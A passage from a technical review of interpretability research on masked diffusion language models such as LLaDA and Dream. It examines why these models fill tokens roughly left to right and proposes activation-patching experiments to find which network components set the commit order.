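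LLaDA's high similarities may also have a simpler source. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that a single channel, one of the numbers that make up each vector, is extremely large at every position through the first half of LLaDA's layers. Suppose this channel has the value $c$ in two vectors, the remaining channels of each vector have length $r$, and the cosine similarity of those remainders is $\rho$. The similarity of the full vectors is then

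$$\frac{c^2 + r^2\rho}{c^2 + r^2}$$

If $c$ is three times $r$, the similarity is 0.9 even when the remainders have nothing in common. The channel would raise the similarity between neighbouring tokens as well as between layers. Goel and colleagues found high similarity between neighbours in roughly the same layers, 0 to 15, so this one channel could account for much of LLaDA's apparent lack of recency bias. Recomputing the similarities without the channel would show how much.

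Conzelmann and colleagues recomputed the similarity between layers without the large channel. It fell considerably but stayed higher than in Llama-3.1-8B, so some redundancy is real. Their pruning results support this. When they removed half of the weights, LLaDA scored 8.4% higher if the early layers lost more weights than the late ones, while Llama scored 8.4% lower. The large channel itself is not redundant. Without it, LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems fell from 83% to zero, and the model repeated a single word.

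Two models of 160 million parameters were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one autoregressive and one with masked diffusion. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four, it was 0.787 and 0.829. Neither the architecture nor the data can explain this difference, so training with masks from the start seems to make early layers more alike. Dream started from Qwen's weights and still shows Qwen's pattern after 580 billion tokens of masked training, which is good evidence that the starting weights have a lasting effect.

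Dream's weights also evidently remain compatible with changes that an autoregressive model learns under a causal mask. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) took the weight changes that an autoregressive model had acquired in later fine-tuning and added them to Dream. Dream then solved 40.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a maths test, but only 30.4% without the changes to the MLP layers.

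These results are compatible with the rewiring that Kong and colleagues found for Countdown. Similarity between layers measures how much each layer changes a vector, not what the layer computes, so two networks can have the same similarity profile but use different circuits.

### How much of Dream's order is inherited

Goel and colleagues argue that Dream's Qwen-like vectors explain why such models generate autoregressively, but they did not measure the generation order. LLaDA is a problem for this explanation because its layers look quite different from Qwen's, yet it also tends to generate from left to right, with a Global-ARness of 0.73. Inherited structure is therefore not necessary for a left-to-right order, although it may strengthen one.

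Dream uses relevant examples better when they are to the left of the mask, which is consistent with a preference inherited from Qwen. But Dream's attention sinks move during generation, while Qwen's stays on the first token, so conversion did change how attention works.

At most, conversion might explain why Dream's Global-ARness, at 0.92, is even higher than LLaDA's. That gap is hard to interpret because LLaDA's score comes from decoding in blocks and the two models differ in more than their starting weights. The studies above make it likely that Dream retains much of Qwen's processing, but it is unknown how much of Dream's commit order depends on that processing.

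A controlled comparison would need four models with the same architecture, diffusion data and loss. Two would start from autoregressive weights and two from random ones, and one model in each pair would use the shifted prediction. Each model would then fill one position per step by confidence, without blocks, and researchers would measure the order. If the inherited weights matter, the two converted models should fill positions in a more left-to-right order than the other two. If the shift matters, the two shifted models should be more left-to-right than the two unshifted ones. If all four show the same left-to-right tendency, the cause must be something they share, such as the data or the prompt's place before the answer.

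Parts of this experiment already exist. Ye and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Dream from the weights of LLaMA3.2-1B and another from scratch, with 200 billion tokens, but reported only the loss, which was lower for the converted model throughout. Measuring the commit order at checkpoints with equal loss would take little compute and be a good first step. They also found that a high learning rate quickly erases the left-to-right knowledge in the starting weights. If that knowledge determines the commit order, models converted at different learning rates should favor left-to-right order to different degrees. *SDAR* (2025) trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on the same data and then adapted both to generate in blocks, which would allow a similar comparison within each block.

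A more demanding test would start from an autoregressive model trained to write from right to left and convert it with the shift reversed, so that the model predicts each token from the position on its right. The text and prompts would be the same as for an ordinary conversion. If converted models inherit their order from the original model, this one should favor right-to-left order more than one converted from a left-to-right model.

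## Internal features and the choice of the next token to fill in

A confidence-based sampler chooses which position to fill next using only the network's final probabilities, so anything inside the network that influences the order must do so through those probabilities. Researchers can look for such influences in residual stream features, in the predictions that form from layer to layer, and in the final token scores.

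### Features before and after a commit

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They used about 16,000 features to represent the residual stream at six layers of each model, from shallow to deep, and trained separate autoencoders for masked and visible positions.

A language model then wrote a description of each feature it examined. One feature is active on the letters "ht", another on mentions of the Internet of Things. The descriptions vary in quality. When a second model used them to predict which texts would activate a feature, it was right every time for "ht" but only 29% of the time for a feature described as responding to the letter "e". None of the four features that Wang and colleagues present in detail concerns position or confidence.

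The features affect what the model writes. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream at every denoising step. With a feature for audio terms, Dream continued "Once upon a time" with sentences about sound and speakers. They generated 30 tokens in 30 steps, so they could have compared the order in which steered and unsteered runs committed tokens, but they scored only the text, for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was.

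The features also do not fully capture the activations. When Wang and colleagues replaced the residual stream in an early layer with its sparse reconstruction, the loss sometimes fell. The part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out therefore affects predictions, and confidence could depend on it.

To follow the features through a run, Wang and colleagues take the strongest few at a position and compare them from one step to the next. While position $i$ still holds a mask, its stability in layer $\ell$ at step $k$ is the Jaccard index of the two sets:

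$$S_{\ell,k,i} = \frac{|F_{\ell,k,i}\cap F_{\ell,k-1,i}|}{|F_{\ell,k,i}\cup F_{\ell,k-1,i}|}$$

Here $F_{\ell,k,i}$ is the set of strongest features. If the four strongest are a, b, c and d at one step and a, b, c and e at the next, the two sets have three features in common out of five distinct features, so the stability is 0.6.

After the sampler fills position $i$ at step $k_i$, the same comparison gives the drift, averaged over the rest of the $T$ steps:

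$$D_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{T-k_i}\sum_{k=k_i+1}^{T}\big(1-S_{\ell,k,i}\big)$$

Suppose a position receives its token at step 3 of 6, and the similarities at steps 4, 5 and 6 are 0.6, 1 and 1. The drift is $(0.4+0+0)/3$, or about 0.13. Neither measure includes the jump at step 3, when the token replaces the mask.

Both measures ignore how strong the features are. A feature can double in strength without changing the result, while two weak features that trade places at the cut-off lower the stability. The strongest feature at each position stayed largely the same throughout the runs, so most of the change that Wang and colleagues measured must be among the weaker features.

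### How the order changes the features

Wang and colleagues gave Dream-7B 800 GSM8K questions and generated each answer in 128 steps, one token per step, under three orders.

| Order | Position filled next | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | a random one | 8% |
| Top-k margin | the one with the largest gap between its two likeliest tokens | 56% |
| Entropy | the one with the lowest entropy | 59% |

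Under the random order, which Wang and colleagues call "origin", the features changed only slightly from step to step. Under the two confidence-based orders, features at the remaining masks shifted more at first and then settled quickly, while features in deep layers kept changing after the sampler had filled a position. They conjecture that these dynamics correlate with accuracy and could help in designing better orders.

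The comparison can't show that the features guide the order. Dream keeps no state between steps, so its activations depend only on its current input. All three orders start from the same prompt and the same row of masks, so the features are identical before the first commit. Every later difference between the orders must come from the different tokens each has filled in.

In a confidence-based run, the order of filling affects the features, and the features also help determine which mask the sampler fills next. When the order is random, confidence no longer affects which position is filled. The experiment therefore shows how the features develop with and without that effect, but it doesn't identify which features produce the confidences.

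The reason the features change so little under the random order is less obvious. Visible neighbours probably don't explain it. Under confidence-based decoding, Dream nearly always fills the leftmost remaining mask, so a new token usually has a masked neighbour only on its right. A token placed at random in a nearly empty answer usually has a mask on both sides. If features responded mainly to adjacent text, the random order should have caused more change early on, but it caused less.

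The content of the new tokens is a more likely explanation. The first words of a solution narrow down much of what follows, whereas the most likely token for a random position in an empty answer is often a common word or padding. The 8% accuracy also suggests that the random runs rarely built a coherent solution for the features to respond to.

Researchers could test this by taking finished, correct solutions and revealing their tokens to the network in a random order. If the features then shifted as much as in the confidence-based runs, the quality of the text would explain the difference. If the features barely shifted, the order would matter.

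The stability average also covers different positions. It includes only those still masked, and a confidence-based sampler fills in the most certain positions first. The ones it leaves may have less stable features from the start. But this effect should grow as the run goes on, and Wang and colleagues saw the largest shifts early, so it probably isn't the main cause.

Three orders are too few to establish a correlation with accuracy, especially when two of them behave almost alike. A better test would use the 800 questions to check whether, within one order, correct answers had larger early shifts than incorrect answers to questions of similar difficulty.

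### Where and when token identities settle

Features describe what a position represents, but a sampler needs a candidate token. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used the logit lens to find where candidates appear. At each layer and denoising step, they read off the most likely token at every position and counted how often it matched the finished text. They studied LLaDA, Dream and two smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data, but SEDD uses a different loss.

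| Model | How the final tokens appear | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | gradually, over layers and steps | 87% |
| SEDD | gradually, over layers and steps | 86% |
| Dream | abruptly, at layer 22 of 28 | 93% |
| LLaDA | abruptly, at layer 26 of 32 | 100% |

In MDLM, for example, agreement halfway through generation was 11% after the first of the twelve layers, 38% after the sixth and 60% after the last. At the final step, agreement after the same layers was 21%, 55% and 87%.

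These figures count visible tokens as well as masks. Almost every token is visible by the final step, so the 87% mostly reflects the network's ability to reproduce text it has been given. For masked positions alone, agreement in MDLM's last layer rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. The starting value is close to what guessing a very common token everywhere would achieve. At the last step, nearly half of the masks received a token other than the one the network ranked highest, partly because MDLM samples its tokens at random.

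Zhou and colleagues report that agreement at Dream's visible positions peaked at 97.6% at step 32 and fell to 66.4% at step 63. They attribute the drop to the model's unfamiliarity with nearly complete texts. However, the training loss covers only masked positions, so Dream never learned what to output for a visible token. We can therefore infer little from these numbers about how its predictions at masked positions develop.

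The abrupt change in the two large models may also reflect a limit of the lens. In MDLM, the plain logit lens never exceeded about 8% agreement. When Zhou and colleagues included the adjustment that MDLM's output layer makes for the noise level, agreement reached 87% from the same activations. Agreement can therefore be low even when a prediction is present, because the lens fails to decode it. In Dream and LLaDA, the choice between tokens may take shape before layers 22 and 26 and only become decodable by the output layer there. Zhou and colleagues also examined only about half of the layers in these models, so the boundaries are approximate.

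Steering can work best at different layers from those where a probe is most accurate. In MDLM, a linear probe for sentiment was most accurate at layer 8, but steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 for layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, steering the later layers worked better. A search for the source of an ordering bias should therefore also cover layers other than those where a probe predicts confidence most accurately.

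### What early settling could mean for confidence

If the boundaries in Dream and LLaDA are real, the token each model eventually predicts becomes its top candidate only in about the last six layers. The differences in confidence between masked positions would then also settle in those layers. This fits Rulli and colleagues' finding that steering affected LLaDA's confidence mainly in the late layers.

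Wang and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost equally well in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers, but much less well at layer 27, the last in the network. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change the representations closest to the output most. The layers near the output would be a natural place to look for the effects of fine-tuning on order, although they depend on information from earlier layers.

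A token that settles in an early layer does not necessarily end up with high confidence. In the example about the capital of France, "The" might rank first at position 1 from layer 5 onwards but finish with a confidence of 0.61 because "Paris" stays close behind. The full stop at position 5 might not rank first until layer 24 but finish at 0.94. The sampler would then fill position 5 first. The lens as Zhou and colleagues used it records which token ranks first but not the size of its lead, which affects confidence.

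A prediction can settle many denoising steps before the sampler commits it. For example, a masked position can have the same leading token for 50 steps while the sampler fills other positions where confidence is higher. The sampler could have placed that token at any of those steps, so its late position in the commit order is weak evidence of when the network arrived at the prediction.

To connect settling with the order in which masks are filled, researchers would have to record the layer from which each mask's top token stays the same, then check whether that layer predicts the model's confidence at that position and when the mask is filled. Agreement averaged over all positions can't show this.

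Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to track topic, sentiment and style features during generation. In MDLM, topic features completed half of their growth within the first 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the steps. In Dream, all growth came in the last quarter. They think this is probably because Dream's starting weights came from an autoregressive model.

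The settings suggest a simpler cause. Zhou and colleagues list 256 steps for Dream and a length of only 64 tokens. After $i$ steps, a standard schedule with equal intervals fills a share $1/(256-i)$ of the remaining masks. With all 64 masks still in place, that comes to

$$\frac{64}{256-i}$$

tokens, which is less than one until $i = 192$. A sampler that rounds this number down would fill nothing for the first 192 steps, which are exactly the first three quarters of the run. The input would stay the same throughout, so the features could not change either. This would explain why the first six of the eight blocks of steps contributed nothing at all to the growth, which would be a surprising result if Dream were merely slow.

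It would also fit the results of their steering method, which steers most strongly at the steps where an attribute's features normally grow. The method gave better text quality than the next-best schedule or feature-based alternative in 24 of 28 comparisons, and all four exceptions were in Dream. If no tokens appear in the first 192 steps, steering during those steps has no effect on the text, so a schedule that avoids them gains nothing. Counting the tokens filled at each step would show whether this is the case. For now, the late growth in Dream is weak evidence about its starting weights.

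### Changing the order through the token scores

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, changed the scores that enter the sampler's ranking. Their aim was to control style, such as reading level or politeness. They first compared token frequencies in labelled texts and gave each token $v$ a score $s(v)$ for how typical it is of the desired style. During generation, they add a bias to the token's logit at every mask:

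$$\tilde{z}_{i,v} = z_{i,v} + \lambda\, b(v), \qquad b(v) = \mathrm{clip}\big(s(v), -8, 8\big)$$

Clipping limits extreme scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bias, at 0.7 for LLaDA and 0.5 for Dream. For elementary English, clipping reduces the score of the word "people" from 13.67 to 8. Its logit in LLaDA therefore rises by $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$, which multiplies its odds against a token with no bias by about 270.

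The sampler then calculates confidence from the changed logits. As with the mask fraction, the same change at every mask can still affect their confidences unequally. For a small change in strength,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i(v)}{\partial \lambda} = b(v) - \sum_u p_i(u)\,b(u)$$

Confidence at a mask rises if its leading token's style score is above the average for that mask's candidates, and falls if it is below. The table shows an invented example in which "people" receives a bias of 2 and the other words receive none.

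| Mask | Before the bias | After the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" 0.70, "a" 0.30 | "the" 0.70, "a" 0.30 |
| 2 | "citizens" 0.60, "people" 0.40 | "people" 0.83, "citizens" 0.17 |
| **Filled first** | **mask 1** | **mask 2** |

The bias changes both the word at mask 2 and the order in which the masks are filled. With a weaker bias of 0.3, "citizens" would still be the most likely word at mask 2, but its lower probability would reduce the confidence there. In this example, the order reverses only above a bias of about 1.25.

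An and Han argue that tokens typical of the target style tend to be filled in earlier, and that the network then conditions on them when it predicts the remaining masks. This follows from the method when the bias is strong enough, but they did not measure the order in which tokens were filled in. Their setup would have suited this measurement because each answer was a single block.

The style results don't show how much the filling order contributes. With the bias, a judge model assigned 56.5% of LLaDA's rewritten texts and 65.5% of Dream's to the intended reading level, compared with 40.5% and 30.5% for the better of two other methods. Much of this gain could have occurred with any filling order, because the bias makes suitable words more likely at every mask.

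Using the two sets of scores separately would isolate the effect of order. One run would choose tokens with the biased scores but rank positions with the original ones, and a second run would do the reverse. If the second run also changed the style of the text, that would show that order alone can affect style.

Such an experiment would confirm that token scores control the order, as UNCODE's weights also do, but it would not show where the original scores come from. An and Han apply their bias after the network's last layer, so the sampler can choose a different mask at that step without a change in any attention head or feature.

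## How to test whether a component causes the order

To show that a network component causes the order, a researcher has to change it and check whether the sampler then fills the positions in a different order. No published study appears to have done this with activation patching, so the test described here is a proposal that combines established methods.

The closest existing work is *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, in which Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) patched activations in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B to find where these models retrieve facts. They ran each model on a statement with only the answer masked, then again with the subject masked too, which removed the information that identifies the answer. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this restored. A test of order can use the same procedure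 but must measure a different outcome.

### Measuring which of two masks comes first

Take two masked positions, $i$ and $j$, with confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$. The outcome is the difference between their logarithms:

$$D = \log c_i - \log c_j$$

A sampler that ranks masks by confidence picks $i$ over $j$ if $D$ is positive and $j$ over $i$ if $D$ is negative. Multiplying both confidences by the same factor leaves $D$ unchanged, so $D$ is unaffected by a patch that scales confidence equally at every mask, as a patch to the mask-fraction signal might.

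The test needs three runs. A useful clue is next to $i$ in the clean run and next to $j$ in the altered run. The patched run uses the altered input, but the researcher replaces one component's output with its output from the clean run. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Confidence at $i$ | Confidence at $j$ | $D$ | Preferred mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.27 | +1.2 | $i$ |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.3 | $j$ |
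| Patched | 0.62 | 0.34 | +0.6 | $i$ |

The recovery $R$ is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{0.6+0.3}{1.2+0.3} = 0.6$$

The patch recovers 60% of the difference and reverses the order of the two masks. Any recovery above 20% would have reversed the order, because $D$ only had to rise by 0.3 to reach zero. A recovery of 10% would have raised $D$ to −0.15, and the sampler would still have chosen $j$ first.

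A large recovery can also leave the order unchanged. Suppose $D$ is +0.2 in the clean run and −1.3 in the altered one. The gap is 1.5 again, but a patch that recovers 60% of it raises $D$ to −0.4, which is still negative. The order would reverse only if the patch recovered more than about 87% of the gap. A study should therefore report how often the order reverses as well as the average recovery. It should also leave out pairs in which the clean and altered values of $D$ are almost equal, because dividing by a tiny gap turns noise into very large recoveries.

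Patching studies often compare the logits of two tokens at one position. This shortcut doesn't work across positions. If $z_i$ is the logit of the leading token at $i$, and $Z_i$ is the sum of $e^z$ over all the logits there, then

$$D = (z_i - z_j) - (\log Z_i - \log Z_j)$$

The $Z$ terms don't cancel here because the two tokens are at different positions. A component can therefore change the order without changing the leading token's logit at either mask, for example by lowering the logits of competing tokens at $i$. Reporting $c_i$ and $c_j$ separately would also show whether a patch raised one confidence or lowered the other.

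### Matched inputs

The clean and altered inputs should differ in only one property and have the same fraction of masked tokens. Guo and colleagues masked the subject, so their inputs would not be suitable. In a 12-token statement with a one-token answer and a three-token subject, masking the subject as well as the answer would raise the masked fraction from 8% to 33%, which could change confidence by itself. Replacing the subject with another of the same length would remove the clue to the answer without adding masks.

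**Visible neighbours.** Catruna and Radoi built inputs that vary only in which of a mask's neighbours are visible. Of the eight tokens closest to a mask, they showed their small networks none, one, the four on one side, or all eight. They masked more or fewer distant tokens to keep the number of masks constant. A test of order would do the same with two masks, $i$ and $j$, with the visible tokens beside $i$ in the clean input and beside $j$ in the altered one.

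**Distance to the prompt.** Adding filler between the question and the answer would change the length of the text and the mask fraction. Moving existing filler avoids this:

| Positions | Clean input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | filler | question |
| 41–50 | question | question |
| 51–90 | question | filler |
| 91–100 | end of the prompt | end of the prompt |
| 101–200 | masks | masks |

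The question moves 40 positions further from the answer, while half the input is masked in both cases. The last ten tokens of the prompt stay in place so that the tokens next to the first mask don't change.

Answer length is the hardest property to isolate. A longer answer has more masks, so the mask fraction stays the same only if visible tokens are added too. For example, a researcher could compare 100 masks after 100 visible tokens with 200 masks after 200 visible tokens, placing the extra filler at the very start. The masks to compare could be the first and the hundredth of the answer. The hundredth is the last in the short answer but in the middle of the long one. Patches would have to match positions by their distance from the start of the answer, and the second hundred masks in the long answer would have no counterpart.

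The expected tokens at $i$ and $j$ should also be of the same type. *What Gets Unmasked First?* (2026) measured when LLaDA and Dream commit different kinds of token while turning structured data into sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, entities such as names came at 0.385 on average in LLaDA and 0.423 in Dream, while punctuation came at 0.631 and 0.616. If the expected token were a name at $i$ and a comma at $j$, the difference in type could hide an effect of position.

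It is safest to use the same mask pattern in both inputs, except where the tested property requires a change, because inputs with the same number of masks can still differ in difficulty. In *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked 4, 8, 16 or 32 digits in worked arithmetic solutions, along with the final answer. For the same problem and number of masks, LLaDA and Dream got the answer wrong 17 to 30 percentage points more often when the total entropy at the masked digits was high than when it was low. The researchers did not match the mask patterns for distance from the answer, which may explain part of the gap.

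### Where to patch

The search could start with the copying circuit's neighbour heads and the heads that attend to sinks. A patch aimed at the final prediction for $i$ goes at position $i$ in LLaDA and position $i-1$ in Dream.

Patching only the masks could miss the cause. Guo and colleagues restored activations in LLaDA one position at a time and found that information about a fact stayed at the subject's position through most of the network, reaching the mask only around layers 25 to 28. Patching the mask in the middle layers recovered almost nothing. If a clue affects confidence in the same way, a test of order has to patch the clue's position as well.

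High recovery from restoring a late layer shows that the information passes through that layer, not that the layer computes it. When Guo and colleagues restored layers 18 to 25 at the subject, they recovered the whole effect even with the early layers blocked, because the patch supplied a result that had already been computed. Restoring the early layers while blocking the late ones recovered only 2%.

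In these experiments, most of the effect of LLaDA's first attention layer remained when the subject could attend only to the words describing the relation, such as "is the capital of", but the effect disappeared when the subject could attend only to masks. Restricting a head's attention to one kind of connection at a time would likewise show whether its effect on $D$ comes from visible neighbours, the prompt or other masks.

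### Why rotary encoding needs its own intervention

Copying the residual stream at each question token from the clean run into the run with the moved question restores the question's content but not its distance from the answer. The patch does not change the rotations inside each attention layer, which still follow the tokens' current positions.

A token's distance from a mask can change how much attention it receives from that mask, even when the token's residual stream is identical. For example, a question token at position 86 in the clean input is 15 positions from the first mask, but at position 46 in the altered input it is 55 positions away. Suppose one pair of numbers in the query and key rotates by 0.03 radians per token and adds 3 to the attention score when the query and key point in the same direction. The pair adds $3\cos(0.45) = 2.7$ at a distance of 15 and $3\cos(1.65) = -0.24$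 at a distance of 55. With everything else equal, the token gets about 19 times less attention relative to the others in the altered input.

A researcher could test the rotation directly by changing the position numbers inside selected heads and leaving the residual stream unchanged. Those heads would then rotate the question's keys as if the question were still at positions 41 to 90 and the filler at 1 to 40. If $D$ moved back towards its clean value, the effect of distance would depend on rotation in those heads. Copying the heads' attention weights from the clean run would be less informative, because those weights reflect the text's content as well as its position.

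The reverse experiment is also necessary. Lower layers can use the rotations to estimate a mask's position and store that estimate in the residual stream, and a residual-stream patch transfers it. The two interventions therefore measure different parts of a positional effect.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a related example from small networks that process bracket sequences. A probe could decode distance from the residual stream, but removing the part the probe used hardly changed accuracy. Blocking attention to the one relevant earlier position made accuracy collapse. In LLaDA, probes might likewise decode a position signal that has little effect on the order and miss a rotation that has a large effect.

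Changing the rotations may make the head fail only because the new position numbers produce distances longer than any in training. Exchanging two pieces of text within the trained length, as here, avoids this.

### One step and a whole generation

Patching a component in a single forward pass shows whether it affects how the model ranks the masked positions in one text. Over a whole generation, the first changed choice alters the input to the next step, so the effect can grow.

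Suppose an answer has four masks, and the network is always most confident about a mask next to the most recently filled position. Normally, the sampler fills positions 1, 2, 3, 4 in order. If patching a component at the first step makes the sampler start at position 4, it then continues with 3, 2, 1. Kendall's $\tau_b$ falls from +1 to −1, even though the patch directly changed only the first choice.

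Using fixed intermediate texts separates the patch's direct effect at each step from the effects of earlier changes to the text. In the notation of *Scheduling Thoughts*, $x^M$ is a text $x$ with masks at the positions in the set $M$. The researcher takes a finished answer $x$ and a fixed sequence of mask patterns $M_1, M_2, \dots$, each with one mask fewer than the last. At step $k$, the network receives $x^{M_k}$, regardless of which positions the sampler would have filled. The researcher records $D$ and the sampler's choice with and without the patch at each step.

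In the four-token example, the choice would differ only at step 1 on the prepared texts, while all six pairs would be reversed in the free run. Both results are correct, but only the first measures the component's direct effect. Conversely, a component might shift $D$ slightly at every step without changing any choice, and the free run would then show no effect.

In free runs, the texts also differ once the patched run fills a different position from the clean run. No clean activation then corresponds to the patched run's text, so copying the clean run's step-20 activation into step 20 of the patched run would mix information from two different texts. The researcher can instead patch only the first step and let generation continue, which measures the effect of one early change. To intervene throughout, they can remove the component or replace its output with an average at every step.

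The effect of an intervention can also depend on the stage of generation. Guo and colleagues cite work by Park and Jo on editing facts in masked diffusion models, in which an edit fitted to a fully masked answer became less effective once some of the answer's tokens were visible. When Guo and colleagues included partly visible answers in their own fitting procedure, its score on LLaDA rose from 0.250 to 0.430. An activation that shifts the ranking when the answer is fully masked might therefore have much less effect when half the answer is visible.

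The effect of patching depends even more sharply on the step in reasoning models that work through a fixed number of internal steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) corrupted one input to a small three-layer model and restored activations at different steps. Patching the token just before the internal steps restored accuracy completely, patching the first step recovered about 80%, and patching late steps recovered nothing. This was not a diffusion model, and its internal steps produce no visible tokens, but the result shows that a patch at one arbitrary step could miss a real cause.

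For all these runs, the sampler should fill one position per step, always take the most likely token, and not divide the sequence into blocks. Random draws would add differences between runs that the patch did not cause.

### Changing the sampler while keeping the network

Patching can show whether a component affects the order in which tokens are filled, but a separate comparison is needed to show whether that order affects the text. The simplest way is to keep the network fixed and change the sampler. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaDA-8B Instruct in *Thinking Out of Order*. They asked for the answer before the reasoning, so that the answer was near the start of the output, and recorded the step at which the last answer token appeared. Each output had 256 tokens, filled one at a time.

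Each test problem contains a few numbers hidden in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and the model must give the result of a formula that uses them. The table gives the average step at which the answer was complete.

| Formula | Strict left-to-right | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $X+Y+Z$ | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| $X+Y-Z$ | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| $(X+Y)\times Z$ | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$ | 13.4 | 203.1 |

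The columns differ only in the rule for choosing positions, so that rule causes the 190-step difference in the last row. The confidence rule delays the answer because LLaDA is less certain of it. The small rise in the left-to-right column is probably due to longer answers.

Yu and colleagues argue that this delay lets LLaDA work out the reasoning before it commits to an answer and makes it less sensitive to the requested format. Their accuracy figures only partly support this.

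| Rule for choosing positions | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 74.7 | 60.0 | 19.7 |
| Highest confidence | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17.0 |
| Lowest entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | 9.8 |
| Random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| Strict left-to-right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26.3 |

The autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B lost 68.0% of its accuracy when it had to give the answer first, far more than LLaDA did under any rule. Within LLaDA, strict left-to-right filling suffered most, as the explanation predicts. But random filling lost less than filling by confidence, although it takes no account of how hard a token is. (The 17.0% for confidence also exceeds the limit of 14% that Yu and colleagues give in their abstract.)

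A random order delays the answer too. With 256 positions, it completes a four-token answer at step 206 on average, about as late as the 203.1 steps for the hardest formula. So avoiding an early commitment to an answer may be enough to protect accuracy, whether or not the order depends on confidence. The long delay did not help on the hardest formula, where LLaDA answered only one of 109 problems correctly.

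He and colleagues found larger effects on GSM8K with a rule that fills every mask whose confidence is at least 0.9. LLaDA solved 76.35% of the problems when the rule was applied within blocks of 32 tokens, and 54.59% without blocks. Dream's score fell from 81.73% to 35.56%. Dream often committed end-of-text tokens early, which cut its answers short.

Dream's default sampler doesn't use blocks either, yet it reached 81.35% and filled the answer roughly from left to right. It divides the logits by a temperature of 0.1, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9, and then fills the position with the lowest entropy. In one example, Dream's order reversed when He and colleagues removed both the temperature scaling and the probability cutoff.

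Ties could explain this, although He and colleagues do not propose it. If two candidates at a mask have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rest is spread thinly, the temperature changes the two values to about 0.90 and 0.10. The second adjustment then discards all but the first candidate, so the entropy is exactly zero. Many masks could tie at zero this way, and the software would have to choose among them. If it took the leftmost, Dream would write from left to right for a reason that has little to do with the network. The Global-ARness of 0.92 that Li and colleagues measured could partly reflect such ties if they used similar settings. A patching study should therefore calculate $D$ from the unadjusted probabilities and record how often the sampler breaks a tie.

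### Changing the network while keeping the sampler

In the second half of the comparison, the researcher keeps the sampler the same and patches or removes a component. A change in the text could then come from the new order, different predictions at the same positions, or both.

Replaying commit orders separates these effects. The researcher records the order in which the network commits tokens with and without the component, then forces each version to follow the other's order. Forcing a recorded order should be easy in Dream because its software accepts the ranking rule as a setting, and *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) replaces that rule with its own. The accuracies below are invented.

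| Network | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | its own | 60% |
| Component removed | its own | 50% |
| Component removed | recorded from the intact network | 57% |
| Intact | recorded from the network without the component | 54% |

Removing the component lowers the score by 10 points. Restoring the original order while the component is still removed reduces the loss to 3 points, so the changed order accounts for the other 7. The last row gives a similar estimate of 6 points, which is the loss when the intact network uses the changed order. If the two estimates differed greatly, the effect of the changed order would depend on whether the component was present, and a single figure for that effect would be misleading.

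This comparison can also identify a component that affects the text but not the order. In that case, replaying the intact order would recover none of the lost accuracy.

### How a patch can mislead

**Unnatural activations.** A patched run can contain a combination of activations that no real text would produce, and the network's response may be unrelated to normal generation. The risk is high when the source and target have different masks. For example, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extracts its steering vectors from a pass over the prompt alone, with no masks, whereas the input during generation contains masks until the end. One can check for this problem by copying the same component from another text with the same layout as the altered input. This patch is equally unnatural, but it should leave $D$ roughly unchanged.

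Patching only part of a component's output can also mislead. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such a patch can activate a route through the network that is inactive on the original input. The patch then changes the network's output through a route the network does not normally use to produce it.

Testing components one at a time can make an important group look irrelevant, because its members may be redundant or compensate for one another. In LLaDA, no single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3% of the effect that Guo and colleagues measured, but MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 78%. Adding the first attention layer raised this to 94%.

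The effects of removing components one at a time can also add up to more than the total effect. In one of the two-layer models that Catruna and Radoi trained, copying gave a benefit of 3.88 nats. Removing the main previous-token head reduced that benefit by 2.47 nats, and removing the main next-token head reduced it by 1.88, for a sum of 4.35. The reductions overlap because both heads feed the same copying step. Components that seem to share a task should therefore be tested together as well as separately.

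Later layers may also undo a change, as they did when Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA's internal representation of its progress in an early layer. If a patch shifts the ranking halfway through the network but not at the end, that suggests later layers undid its effect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two measures, probability and logit difference, for the same patches in GPT-2 XL. The last word of a subject seemed more important relative to the middle words under probability than under logit difference.

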